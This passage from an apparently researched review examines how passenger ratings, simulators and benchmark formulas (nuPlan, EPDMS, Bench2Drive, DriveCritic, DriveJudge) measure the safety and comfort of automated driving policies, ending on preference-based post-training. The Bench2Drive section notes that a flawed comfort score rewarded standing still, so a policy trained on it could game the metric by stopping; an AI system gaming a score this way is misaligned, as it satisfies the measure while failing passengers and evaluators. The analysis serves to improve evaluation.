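The safety result deserves more attention than its sign test suggests, because that test ignores how strongly people answered. Six of the eight people who felt safer at 80 per cent chose "definitely", while both people who felt less safe chose "partially". The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which gives stronger answers more weight, gives p = 0.02 for safety and 0.09 for overall preference. Correcting for testing three questions would raise the safety p-value to about 0.06. The result hints at a real difference but doesn't show what caused it.

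### What else could explain the answers?

The wording of the questions is the most serious problem. The answer options named the share of automated cars, as in "Traffic in the scenario with 20% of AVs was definitely smoother". Participants who expected automated cars to be safe could have chosen the 80 per cent ride, and those who distrusted automation the 20 per cent ride, without noticing anything on the road.

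Previati and colleagues avoided this in an earlier test by not telling drivers the share of automated cars. Participants drove through a three-way roundabout with 20 and 80 per cent automated cars, entering once from each road in each condition. Six found the traffic smoother at 80 per cent, four found it smoother at 20 per cent and two noticed no difference. Three felt safer at 80 per cent, three felt safer at 20 per cent and six noticed no difference. The apparent safety advantage did not appear, although the physical difference between the rides was larger. In simulation, the average crossing time in that roundabout fell by 25 per cent, from 6.27 to 4.72 seconds, compared with 6 per cent for all cars in the later test's roundabout.

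This comparison suggests that the labels may have produced much of the later preference, but the roundabouts also differed. Uccello (2023) reports in *Model of autonomous driving in a roundabout scenario*, a master's thesis from the same project, that the team redesigned the roundabout after preliminary tests because vehicles had failed to respect right of way. If automated cars had pulled out when they should have waited, drivers would have had good reason not to feel safer among them, and fixing this could have improved the later ratings. To separate these explanations, the team would have to repeat the later test without telling drivers the share of automated vehicles.

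The order of the rides could also matter. Ferrarotti and colleagues don't report whether everyone drove in the 20 per cent traffic first. If they did, participants had more practice with the simulator by the time they reached the 80 per cent traffic, which would probably have made them feel safer.

Participants also had little to notice. The average human-driven car crossed only half a second faster in the 80 per cent traffic than in the 20 per cent traffic, and each crossing time depends heavily on which other cars are in the roundabout when the driver arrives. If crossing times had a standard deviation of three seconds, a figure chosen only for illustration, a crossing in the 80 per cent traffic would be faster than one in the 20 per cent traffic only about 55 per cent of the time. Drivers might still have noticed other cars stopping less often, but Ferrarotti and colleagues didn't report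 how often cars stopped, so we can't compare participants' answers with a physical measure of smoothness.

The study also can't show how perception changes as automation spreads, because it tested only two traffic conditions. Both included automated cars, so participants never experienced the change from no automated cars to some, which brought human-driven cars their largest gain in the simulation.

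Ferrarotti and colleagues describe the ratings as measures of "passengers' comfort", but the participants were driving. The ratings therefore reflect the experience of sharing a road with automated cars, not of riding in one.

### What the researchers claim

Ferrarotti and colleagues reasonably call these tests preliminary and their conclusions tentative. They write that perceived smoothness "might improve" with more automated cars, note that opinions differed, and ask for a larger, more diverse group of participants.

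Their abstract is less cautious, reporting that participants perceived the 80 per cent traffic as safer and that the result for smoothness was the same. This treats a split of five to four as equivalent to one of eight to two. The conclusion also attributes the overall preference to greater safety and smoother traffic, but none of the three questions was about why participants preferred a ride. Previati and colleagues similarly overstate the earlier test's result when they write that most drivers noticed better flow, since six of twelve did.

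A few minutes in a simulator also can't show how drivers will adapt once automated cars are common. DFG, the German research funding agency, describes a project on this problem and notes that motorway studies have mainly examined single, brief, first encounters. Drivers who meet automated cars every day might come to value their predictability or lose patience with their strict rule-following.

A circular track would be a good place to ask drivers how smooth traffic feels, because the change in traffic there is too large to miss. Stern and colleagues told their drivers that one car would switch between manual and automated control, but not when. If drivers in a similar experiment rated the traffic every minute, researchers could see whether the ratings rose when the stop-and-go wave disappeared and fell when it returned.

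## What can make ratings misleading as evidence of safe driving?

If drivers on a circular track rated the traffic higher once the stop-and-go wave had gone, their ratings would be good evidence that they noticed the smoother flow, but much weaker evidence that the automated car drove safely. Some of the reasons for this, such as small samples, have well-known remedies. Others are harder to fix because people can't notice a fault that doesn't show up during the ride.

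### Too few people, and too alike

Suppose 70 per cent of all passengers would prefer policy A to policy B, and researchers ask a random sample to choose. They usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real preference, known as the study's power. They also accept a 5 per cent risk of reporting a preference when none exists. The standard approximation for the number of people they need is:

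n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) ÷ (0.7 − 0.5)]² ≈ 47

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent risk, counting errors in either direction, and the 0.84 to the 80 per cent power. The square roots measure how much one person's choice varies, first if nobody has a preference and then if 70 per cent prefer A. Dividing by the distance from an even split means that smaller preferences take more people to detect, about 194 for a 60 to 40 preference.

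With ten people, a sign test reaches significance only if at least nine agree. If the true preference is 70 to 30, the test will be significant 15 per cent of the time. A study this small, like the roundabout survey in Milan, will therefore usually miss the preference. Any significant result will exaggerate the preference, because at least 90 per cent of the participants must agree to produce one.

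Adding participants doesn't make a sample more representative if they all come from the same group. Laboratories tend to recruit people who are nearby, such as students, university staff or a carmaker's own employees. A larger sample of students gives a more precise estimate of what students think, but it would still miss the drivers over 65 who preferred a faster style than their own. Even in the survey by Nordhoff and colleagues, which had 1,137 usable responses, 80 per cent of respondents were male, and 35 per cent of those who named their car's brand drove a Tesla.

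The best remedy for an unrepresentative sample is to recruit people who resemble the expected passengers in age, sex and driving experience. If older people make up 20 per cent of those passengers but only 5 per cent of the sample, researchers can also give each older person's rating four times its normal weight. Weighting makes the result depend more on a few people, and it can't help if the sample contains no older people. Recruiting online makes large samples affordable, as it did for He and colleagues, but participants then watch video clips instead of taking rides.

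### Many ratings from one person

Researchers can collect more ratings by having each person rate several rides. In the Leeds comparison of driving styles, Peng and colleagues had each participant rate six drives over two days. But someone who dislikes one sharp bend will probably dislike the next too, so six ratings from one person contain less information than six ratings from different people.

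A mixed-effects model deals with this by splitting each rating into parts:

rating = average for the policy + the person's general leaning + the person's own reaction to the policy + chance variation

The average for the policy is a fixed effect, which is the same for everyone. A rater's general leaning and their reaction to a particular policy are random effects, which differ from person to person, and the model estimates how widely they vary. When each person rates both policies, the leaning cancels out because a generous rater adds the same amount to both. The personal reactions remain, because some people actually like policy A more than others do.

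Suppose the preference for A over B varies between people with a standard deviation of 1 point, and one person's ratings of identical rides vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. If n people each take m rides with each policy, the standard error of the difference between the policies' average ratings (roughly its typical error) is √((1² + 2 × 2² ÷ m) ÷ n).

| Participants | Rides per person with each policy | Standard error |
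|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.95 points |
| 10 | 20 | 0.37 points |
| 200 | 1 | 0.21 points |

Ten people taking 20 rides with each policy produce as many ratings as 200 people taking one ride with each, but the result is much less certain. An analysis that ignored who gave which rating would give an error of 0.21 points for both groups. The true error for the ten people could never fall below 0.32 points, however many rides they took, because their preferences might differ from everyone else's by chance.

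A mixed-effects model shows this uncertainty but does not remove it. If researchers include each person's general leaning but not their personal reaction, the model will still understate the uncertainty. Estimating how much people vary also takes more than a handful of participants. With a fixed budget, it is usually better to pay for more participants than for more rides.

### What a simulator leaves out

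A moving simulator can reproduce only part of a car's motion because it soon runs out of room. Researchers at the carmaker Daimler tested how much this affects comfort ratings. On a test track, 28 people rode in an automated Mercedes as it performed six versions of a lane change and six of slowing down behind another car. Two other groups of 22 experienced the recorded motions in a simulator whose cab slides along a 12.5-metre rail. Everyone rated comfort from 1 to 7.

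One simulator group sat in a cab that faced along the rail, and the system reproduced 60 per cent of the braking and 50 per cent of the sideways acceleration. This group's ratings did not differ significantly from ratings given on the track, either on average or in how they varied between manoeuvres.

For the other group, the cab stood across the rail, so the simulator could reproduce all of the sideways acceleration but only about 17 per cent of the braking. Although the sideways motion was more accurate, the ratings of lane changes matched those from the track less closely. They were lower overall (p = 0.005), and the differences between the six versions also did not match those on the track (p < 0.0001). Stronger sideways acceleration reduced comfort mildly on the track but steeply in the simulator. A likely explanation is that people underestimate speed on a screen, so a full-strength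 push feels too strong for the speed they think they are travelling at.

A simulator has absolute validity if people give the same scores in it as on the road. It has relative validity if the scores differ but the differences between rides stay the same. Suppose two policies score 6 and 5 on the road, and scores in the simulator are always one point lower. The simulator scores of 5 and 4 are wrong, but the first policy is still rated one point higher than the second.

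Even if a simulator distorts some motions more than others, passengers can still rank driving policies correctly when the policies differ in only one kind of motion. For example, if the simulator exaggerates every sideways push, the gentler of two lane changes still feels gentler. But if one policy changes lanes briskly and the other brakes hard, the ranking could be misleading, because the simulator might make the lane changes feel worse than they would on the road and the braking feel better. Researchers can check for this by repeating a few of the rides on a test track.

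The Daimler result is encouraging but does not prove that the better simulator setting matches the track. With 22 people in one group and 28 in the other, the test could have missed a moderate difference. A more convincing test would check whether the real difference is smaller than an acceptable limit set beforehand.

Even a simulator that moves does not put drivers in danger. *Car drivers coping with hazardous events in real versus simulated situations* (Gemonet, Bougard and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 28 people drove a real car around a closed circuit and, a few weeks later, a moving simulator. While they drove at a steady 60 km/h, a gym ball one metre across suddenly crossed in front of them. In the real car, their heart rate rose by about five beats a minute and their breathing by two breaths a minute. In the simulator, they braked 20 per cent more often but showed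 neither sign of stress. Before the ball appeared, driving and bodily measurements had matched between the car and the simulator.

The participants were driving and did not rate an automated car. Still, the result suggests that simulator ratings are more trustworthy for ordinary driving than for frightening moments. This matters because a dangerous driving policy may differ from a safe one mainly in those moments.

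In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) used money to replace some of the danger that a simulator lacks. Their 40 participants used a simulated car that let them watch videos but could require them to take over. Before one drive, the researchers told participants that half their pay depended on how well they drove, although everyone later received the full amount. Average trust was 3.77 out of 7 on this drive, compared with 5.72 on an ordinary one. However, this drive also had heavy rain and a car that swerved slightly, so the effect of the money alone is unknown. Losing pay is also very different from being hurt. When researchers can stage an event safely, using a real car with a safety driver is the better solution.

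### Order, habituation and expectation

All of Ebinger and colleagues' participants took the ordinary drive first. The researchers reasonably argue that this order can't explain the drop in trust, because trust normally grows with use. But people can also become tired or sick over time. Among Gemonet and colleagues' 28 drivers, simulator sickness scores roughly tripled over a drive of about 20 minutes.

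Researchers usually deal with order effects by counterbalancing, in which half the participants try policy A first and the other half try policy B first. If everyone rates the second ride half a point higher, B gains half a point in one group and A gains the same in the other, so the effect cancels out. It doesn't cancel out if its size depends on which policy came first. For example, a rough first ride may greatly raise the rating of a gentle second ride, while a gentle first ride only slightly lowers the rating of a rough one. Researchers can then compare just the first rides, but they will need more participants.

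Researchers can't always reverse the order in which people experience the test conditions. Gemonet and colleagues could not have half their drivers use the simulator first, so they tested 13 other people who drove only the simulator. The order of events within a ride also affects ratings because of the peak-end effect, in which people tend to judge an experience by its most intense moment and its end.

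Ratings also change as people get used to a car. In interviews for *The future of mobility-as-a-service*, 12 of 24 participants said their trust in an automated car had grown over time. One of them had complained that the braking jolted the car, and another that it approached pedestrians too fast. Later ratings may therefore miss a fault that people have stopped noticing, while a short test may underrate a car that they would soon accept. Much of the published research shares the limitation of short tests. According to *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers use partial automation?*, studies of partly automated cars rely largely on simulators and inexperienced participants. Repeated sessions over weeks would show which ratings last.

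Expectations can raise or lower ratings. There is only weak evidence that the word "automated" makes nearby drivers feel less safe, but how a passenger expects such a car to behave can change how a manoeuvre feels. For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis* (2026), Deng and He interviewed 18 people who had recently used robotaxis in China. One expected the car to be "relatively conservative and well-behaved", and was shocked when it suddenly cut in. He might have been less bothered if a human taxi driver had done the same.

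Researchers can reduce the problem by concealing what people are judging, as in the merging experiment in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*. Passengers will usually know that nobody is driving, but researchers can still call the policies "A" and "B". The person who talks to the participants should not know which is which, since a hopeful tone of voice can reveal it.

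### When safety, comfort and trust blur together

A passenger who enjoyed a ride may rate it highly on everything, including safety. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and some questionnaires make it worse.

The perceived safety scale developed by Nordhoff and colleagues is consistent, but it may be closer to a measure of calm than to a judgement about danger. They started with six statements and kept the three that fitted best in a factor analysis, which identifies answers that rise and fall together. "I feel relaxed most of the time" had the strongest link to the common factor (0.88), followed by "I feel safe most of the time" (0.78) and a reversed statement about anxiety (0.67). The statements they dropped included one about being concerned for one's general safety and another about entrusting a close relative's safety to the car.

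The same problem arises when researchers analyse what people say. In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues searched interviews with 99 users of a test version of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software, which needs constant supervision. Their search words for perceived safety included "happy", "relax" and "comfort", and "comfort" was also a search word for trust. They then read the passages, which should have removed some false matches, but a driver who praised a comfortable ride could still have been counted as feeling safe.

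These interviews also show that a driver can feel safe without thinking that the car drives safely. In 7 of the 26 comments that linked braking to feeling safe, the car had not braked as the driver wanted. One driver felt "very safe" because he almost always kept a foot on the accelerator, ready to override sudden braking. His feeling of safety came partly from his own vigilance, and a passenger in the back seat would not have had that reassurance.

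Asking about a specific danger helps, for example "How likely was the car to hit the cyclist?" instead of "How safe did you feel?" Researchers can also test whether passengers separate comfort from safety by including a smooth ride that passes too close to a parked car and a jerky one that leaves plenty of room. If passengers rate the smooth ride higher on both, their safety ratings probably reflect comfort.

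### Crashes too rare to feel

Passengers can't react to a failure that doesn't happen while they are in the car, even if the sample is large and varied and everyone in it separates safety from comfort. For example, if ten people each ride for ten minutes at an average of 40 km/h, they cover only about 67 kilometres (41 miles) in total.

Waymo publishes crash rates for its robotaxis, which had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table shows the chance of a crash in 41 miles at those rates and at the rates Waymo estimates for human drivers on similar streets.

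| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Chance in 41 miles, Waymo | Chance in 41 miles, human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 1 in 36,000 | 1 in 6,400 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 1 in 83,000 | 1 in 15,000 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | about 1 in 2 million | 1 in 115,000 |

By these figures, human drivers have injury crashes more than five times as often as Waymo's cars, but a study that gave ten people short rides would almost certainly include no crash with either. Even if a new driving policy crashed ten times as often as Waymo's, all ten riders would be unharmed in about 3,599 of every 3,600 such studies, and they might well rate it as perfectly safe.

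The comparison with human drivers is less certain than the rates for Waymo's own cars. Waymo must report even minor contact to the American road safety regulator, while the human figures come from police records. The company corrects the human injury rate for unreported crashes, using a national estimate that may not fit every city, but not the rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries. It counts crashes regardless of fault and leaves motorways out of the human figures. These uncertainties don't affect the main point, because even rates several times higher would be far too low for passengers to notice.

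Passengers can notice hard braking, small gaps and near misses, which are much more common than crashes. But a high crash rate doesn't always come with these warning signs, so ratings can miss danger. A car may drive smoothly for thousands of kilometres and then fail to recognise an overturned truck. Staging this failure on a test track would show how people react to it, but estimating how often it happens requires crash records covering very large distances, or simulations that test the software on rare events.

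### Confidence after uneventful rides

People become more confident when nothing goes wrong. One rider Deng and He interviewed had taken more than 100 robotaxi trips. At first he worried that the car might lose power or its signal, but neither happened, and he "gradually" felt "more at ease". A woman who had taken 67 trips said she had trusted the car from the start because she hadn't heard of any bad incidents. Another rider assumed that any robotaxi allowed on the market must be reasonably capable.

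A hundred uneventful trips should do little to reassure a rider about injury crashes. If each trip is 10 kilometres long, a car with Waymo's injury crash rate has a 99.96 per cent chance of completing them all without an injury crash. The chance is still 97.7 per cent for a car that has such crashes ten times as often as human drivers. A rider who initially thought they were equally likely to be in either car should raise the probability of being in the safer one only from 50 to about 51 per cent. The trips are much better evidence that the car seldom gets stuck or loses its signal.

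We can't tell from the interviews how common this growing confidence is. All 18 riders were aged 19 to 29 and had used a robotaxi in the previous six months, so people who gave up after a bad experience may be missing. Some riders found the cars' caution reassuring, while others felt helpless without a driver. One of the researchers panicked when a robotaxi drove abnormally slowly and she couldn't find an emergency button. She eventually reached customer service through an icon on the screen, and a remote operator stopped the car.

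Experience can correct people's trust if they discover what the car can't do. Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues (2018), in *Changes in Trust after Driving Level 2 Automated Cars*, questioned 106 employees of the Dutch infrastructure ministry before and after they drove partly automated cars for about 20 minutes on public roads. Trust rose for two of 12 situations, including ordinary motorway driving (from 4.21 to 4.62 out of 5), which the cars handled well. It fell for five others, with the largest drop for motorway bends (from 3.63 to 2.81), where most drivers had seen a car stray out of its lane.

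Trust also fell for situations that none of the drivers had met, such as a deer crossing the road. The cars could not detect animals, so the lower rating was more accurate. The drivers may have generalised from other mistakes, or learned about the limitation from the expert who sat beside them explaining the system. *Trust in automated vehicles* argues that the range of situations a driver has met matters, as well as how long or how far they have driven. A driver may therefore learn more from twenty minutes of varied driving than from a month on the same motorway.

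A fault may lower trust only briefly. In another of Ebinger and colleagues' drives, the simulated car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Trust dropped by roughly a third, then recovered fully during the same 15-minute drive. The fault had not happened again, but the participants had no evidence that anyone had fixed it. A rating taken at the end of the ride could have shown no sign of the fault.

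Growing confidence in a partly automated car can itself create danger. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) describes ten people who used a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a system that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. According to the corrected results, after a month they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

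A larger study of 29 Volvo drivers, reported in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), had less consistent results. Two of three groups became more distracted in the second half of the month, while the third was distracted more than 30 per cent of the time throughout. In a separate study, 14 people drove a Tesla for a month. Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of initial attention reminders rose by 26 per cent, but the rate at which they escalated fell by 64 per cent because the drivers had learned how to meet the system's requirements in time.

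These studies recorded only behaviour, so they don't prove that the drivers felt safer. But in the simulator study *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), people who trusted the automation more paid less attention to monitoring it. Growing confidence is therefore a plausible explanation, though it is not inevitable. In the on-road study *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands Between Manual and Partially Automated Driving*, drivers said the automation made travelling safer, but they reported more restraint on winding roads and in heavy traffic.

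### What ratings can still predict

Researchers can fairly say that they collect ratings to learn whether people will accept the car and leave the automation on, not to measure crash risk.

There is good evidence that people's feelings about an automated car are related to how often they intervene. In the drive with rain, swerves and a threat to their pay, Ebinger and colleagues' participants trusted the car less and took over more often, 3.3 times on average instead of 1.3. They spent 27 per cent of the time looking at the videos, instead of 42 per cent. Other experiments that Ebinger and colleagues review are less consistent, and some found no link between trust and monitoring.

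The link between perceived safety and everyday use is weaker. In the survey by Nordhoff and colleagues, perceived safety predicted use of the automation only indirectly, through trust. The coefficient was 0.69 between perceived safety and trust and 0.21 between trust and use, and multiplying them gives an indirect effect of only about 0.14. Expecting the automation to make driving more comfortable and pleasant had a stronger effect on use (0.31). All the answers came from one questionnaire, so people who like their cars may have given higher answers throughout.

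Safety ratings matter for acceptance, and a developer has good reason to address a car that frightens its passengers. But of two partly automated cars with equally good software, the one that feels safer could crash more often if its drivers watch the road less.

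## Can ratings be used to score or train driving policies?

A developer may run a new driving policy through thousands of simulated situations overnight, far more than passengers could ride through and rate. Reinforcement learning requires even more scores than testing. Software benchmarks, which are standard sets of test situations with a scoring rule, therefore mostly use fixed formulas rather than human ratings. Some researchers now train models to predict human preferences instead.

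### Comfort as a set of limits

One widely copied formula for comfort comes from nuPlan, a benchmark based on recorded driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. The paper that introduced it, *NuPlan* (2021), proposed measuring comfort by jerk, acceleration, steering rate and oscillation. The final version checks six quantities against limits based on how people normally drive. *SimLingo* (2025) lists these limits as used in another benchmark, Bench2Drive.

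| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Acceleration along the direction of travel | 2.40 m/s² speeding up, 4.05 m/s² slowing down |
| Sideways acceleration | 4.89 m/s² |
| Jerk along the direction of travel | 4.13 m/s³ |
| Jerk in all directions combined | 8.37 m/s³ |
| Turning rate | 0.95 radians per second (about 54°) |
| Change in turning rate | 1.93 radians per second squared |

In nuPlan, one moment outside any limit fails the whole drive. A drive that stays inside the limits gets the same comfort score whether the car brakes at 4 m/s² for every junction or never exceeds 1 m/s². Passengers would probably find the gentler drive more comfortable, since those in Carlowitz and colleagues' test-track study generally preferred the gentler braking rates. The check shows whether a car stays within the range of human driving, which is a much looser standard than comfort.

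That range also varies from place to place. *Shift & Drift* (2026) applies nuPlan's scoring to denser traffic than in the North American recordings. The researchers checked how the recorded human drivers scored under the default limits and concluded that those limits would penalise reasonable driving. They raised the jerk limit from 4.13 to 6.0 m/s³, although passengers in dense traffic presumably don't feel jerk any less.

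Comfort also has little effect on nuPlan's overall score. According to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), it has a weight of 2 out of 16, compared with 5 each for time-to-collision and progress and 4 for keeping to the speed limit. A car that fails the comfort check therefore loses at most an eighth of the maximum score.

### Multiply safety, average the rest

NAVSIM, a benchmark built on a selection of nuPlan's recordings, uses the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS). In its simplest form, the policy sees one recorded moment and plans the next four seconds, while the other vehicles move exactly as they did in the recording. *DriveWLA* (2026) gives the formula:

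EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC) ÷ 16

Each term is a score from 0 to 1. The four multiplied terms cover causing no collision (NC), staying on the drivable area (DAC), driving in the right direction (DDC) and obeying traffic lights (TLC). The averaged terms cover progress (EP), time-to-collision (TTC), lane keeping (LK) and two kinds of comfort. History comfort (HC) joins the plan to the car's recorded past motion before checking it, as *CodeWAM* (2026) explains, so a plan that starts with a sudden change can fail. Extended comfort (EC) compares successive plans and, according to *DriveVLA-M0* (2026), penalises differences in acceleration and jerk between them, which would catch a policy whose plans keep changing.

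Suppose a plan has no safety faults, scores 0.8 for progress, fails history comfort and gets full marks for everything else. Its score is (4 + 5 + 2 + 0 + 2) ÷ 16, or 0.81. The formula's main strength is that the same plan would score zero if it ran a red light, however comfortable the ride. But time-to-collision is one of the averaged terms, so a plan that fails only that check still scores 11 ÷ 16, or 0.69. Failing both comfort checks lowers the score by 0.25, as much as losing 80 per cent of the progress score.

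EPDMS also has a filter that excuses most faults if the recorded human driver committed them too. This prevents some unfair penalties, but it treats whatever the human did as acceptable.

The comfort term may not separate policies in practice. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight policies using an earlier version of the score with a single comfort term. All eight scored at least 99.9 out of 100 for comfort. Collisions, drivable area and progress alone predicted the policies' order on Bench2Drive as well as the full score did (rank correlation 0.90). All eight policies might be smooth, but the limits are so loose that a rough one could also pass.

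### The stuck car that scored as comfortable

Bench2Drive has 220 short routes in a simulator where other traffic reacts to the car. The car would almost always exceed one of nuPlan's comfort limits somewhere on a route, so Bench2Drive divides the drive into one-second segments. The comfort score is the share of segments in which the car stays within every limit.

Suppose two cars spend 40 seconds on a 200-metre route. Car A finishes it at a steady 5 m/s, and the ride is comfortable for half the distance. Car B jolts through the first 20 metres in four seconds, then gets stuck behind a parked van for the remaining 36 seconds.

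| | Car A finishes | Car B gets stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable seconds | 20 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Score per second | 50% | 90% |
| Comfortable two-metre sections | 50 of 100 | 0 of 10 |
| Score per metre driven | 50% | 0% |

A stationary car never exceeds a comfort limit, so Car B is credited with a comfortable segment for every second it stands still. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that real policies had been credited in this way, and that programming errors had made the problem worse. The simulator records 20 frames a second but the comfort code assumed ten, which doubled every jerk value. The code also compared turning rates in degrees with limits in radians. A car that takes a bend of 100-metre radius at 10 m/s turns at 0.1 radians per second, far below the limit of 0.95. The same rate in degrees is 5.7 per second, so the code treated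 it as six times the limit.

The code almost always counted moving cars as uncomfortable. The researchers ran eight policies, corrected the code, and then scored comfort over equal distances instead of equal times.

| Policy | Time stationary | Original comfort | Comfort per metre | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 48% | 46.0 | 37.2 | 46.2 |
| UniAD | 46% | 39.3 | 72.9 | 37.6 |
| SimLingo | 32% | 31.7 | 25.9 | 87.7 |
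| CaRL | 25% | 22.8 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Orion | 23% | 14.8 | 76.0 | 75.3 |
| PDM-Lite | 20% | 22.8 | 35.8 | 96.6 |
| TFv6 | 20% | 19.6 | 29.2 | 94.5 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 7% | 7.8 | 50.3 | 87.2 |

The original comfort score had a correlation of 0.97 with time spent stationary. Correcting the code lowered it to 0.66, and scoring per metre lowered it to 0.06. SimLingo fell from third to last for comfort, while SparseDriveV2 rose from last to fourth.

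The final drop in correlation was almost guaranteed because a car no longer gets points for standing still, so it doesn't prove that the new score measures comfort. As a separate check, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues compared the scores with how fast each policy drove relative to surrounding traffic. Faster policies tended to be less comfortable by the new score (correlation −0.69, p = 0.054), which is plausible, but the researchers didn't compare the new score with passengers' ratings.

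The error also made good driving look uncomfortable. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.73 between the original comfort score and the driving score across twenty published policies. The policy with the highest comfort score was one of the weakest drivers. The paper attributes this to both the reward for inaction and the limits, which come from ordinary driving. Bench2Drive consists of emergencies and other difficult situations that often require hard braking. With the corrected score, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found no sign of this trade-off among eight policies driving at similar speeds, but that is too few to rule out a weaker trade-off.

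The faulty score was misleading for evaluation. Training a policy on it would have been worse, because the policy could have raised its comfort score just by stopping.

### Scoring paths by human preference

A correctly programmed formula can still penalise driving that is reasonable in context. In EPDMS, a car fails the lane-keeping check if it is more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for more than two seconds, even if it is giving a stopped vehicle more room. In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated the score for the trained human drivers in NAVSIM's test recordings. The drivers averaged 0.90 out of 1, losing points mainly for lane keeping and progress, often when they had a good reason to move over or slow down.

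Waymo's Rater Feedback Score uses human judgement instead. For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected 4,021 recordings of rare situations, such as roadworks or animals on the road. For some of these, trained raters chose three possible paths for the next five seconds, including at least one good path, and scored each out of 10. They deducted two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency.

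A policy's own path gets the same score as a rated path if the two stay close together. At speeds of 11 m/s or more, the policy's car may be 4 metres too far ahead or behind after three seconds and 7.2 metres after five, with smaller allowances to the side. Beyond that, the score shrinks:

score = rater's score × 0.1^(d − 1)

Here d is the position error divided by the allowed error, in whichever direction gives the larger result. Suppose raters gave a path 8 points, and a policy follows it slightly too fast. After three seconds the car is 3 metres too far ahead, which is within the allowance, so the score is the full 8. After five seconds it is 9 metres too far ahead, so d is 9 ÷ 7.2 = 1.25 and the score is 8 × 0.1^0.25, or 4.5. If neither of the other rated paths is closer, the average of the two scores is 6.2.

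The final score never falls below 4, which hides serious mistakes. A path that heads straight for a pedestrian gets 4 if it resembles none of the rated paths, and so might a harmless path that the raters didn't choose. The deductions are also surprisingly lenient, given that a single fault can kill someone. A path with one safety fault and no others would score 8, which is above the 6 that Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for a safe path. Raters can deduct more when several faults coincide.

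Song and colleagues asked the simpler question of which of two paths is better. Their DriveCritic dataset contains 5,730 pairs, each with a human driver's path and an alternative. They chose situations in which the human had scored poorly on lane keeping or progress. They then trained a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text, to pick the better path.

The model's choice matched the human choice in 76.0 per cent of the 1,166 test pairs, compared with 41.4 per cent for EPDMS. The comparison is unfair to EPDMS, because the researchers had looked for situations it handles badly. One person, the paper's main author, made the human choices and discarded pairs that were too ambiguous. Nobody measured whether a second person would have agreed. For training, the researchers assumed that the human driver's path was better in one type of situation and had GPT-5, an OpenAI model,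 choose the better path in the other.

The annotator preferred the human driver's path in 912 of the 1,166 test pairs, or 78 per cent. Always choosing the human's path would therefore have matched the annotator slightly more often than DriveCritic did, at 76 per cent. DriveCritic's input didn't identify the human's path, so its result still took some skill. But part of that skill may be recognising human driving, which would be less useful for comparing two policies. The model also changed its preference in 18 per cent of pairs when Song and colleagues swapped the order of the paths.

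*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) combines human judgement with fixed rules. Annotators judged whether drivers had driven reasonably at difficult moments in recorded human driving. The researchers divided the recordings into 33,577 two-second samples, 15 per cent of which showed unreasonable driving. They used the annotators' answers to train a vision-language model to decide which rules apply, while ordinary formulas measure whether the car follows them.

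Suppose a car crosses into the opposite lane to get round roadworks. It scores 1 for both progress and time-to-collision, each with a weight of 5, and 0 for lane keeping, with a weight of 2. The weighted average of all three is 10 ÷ 12, or 0.83. If the model excludes lane keeping as irrelevant here, the average is 10 ÷ 10, or 1.

After removing more ambiguous pairs from DriveCritic's test set, Sun and colleagues found that DriveJudge agreed with the human choice 82.8 per cent of the time and DriveCritic 76.3 per cent. DriveJudge's scores are also easier to check, since a developer can see which rules the car broke and which the model switched off. However, the published formula averages the collision rule with the others, and the model can switch that rule off too. If it does so by mistake, the score could hide a crash. This could not happen if the whole score were multiplied by the collision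 score, as it is in EPDMS.

None of these raters felt the car move. Waymo's raters saw camera images and paths drawn on a screen, and DriveJudge's annotators judged recordings. DriveCritic's pictures show four seconds of driving as eight dots, half a second apart, so a sharp tug lasting 0.3 seconds could fall between two of them. Song and colleagues left comfort out of their analysis partly because people can't judge it reliably by eye. The three methods can help identify sensible decisions, but they provide little evidence of how a ride feels. The raters were also experts or trained observers rather than passengers or nearby drivers.

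### Training on preferences

Most policies that learn to drive start by imitating recorded human drivers. Developers can then refine them with other feedback, a stage called post-training. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, describe several ways to do this with preferences. One is direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of paths and adjusts the policy to reduce this loss:

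loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(p₁ ÷ r₁) − ln(p₂ ÷ r₂)])

The policy currently gives the preferred path probability p₁ and the rejected path probability p₂. Before post-training, these probabilities were r₁ and r₂. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls the strength of the adjustment.

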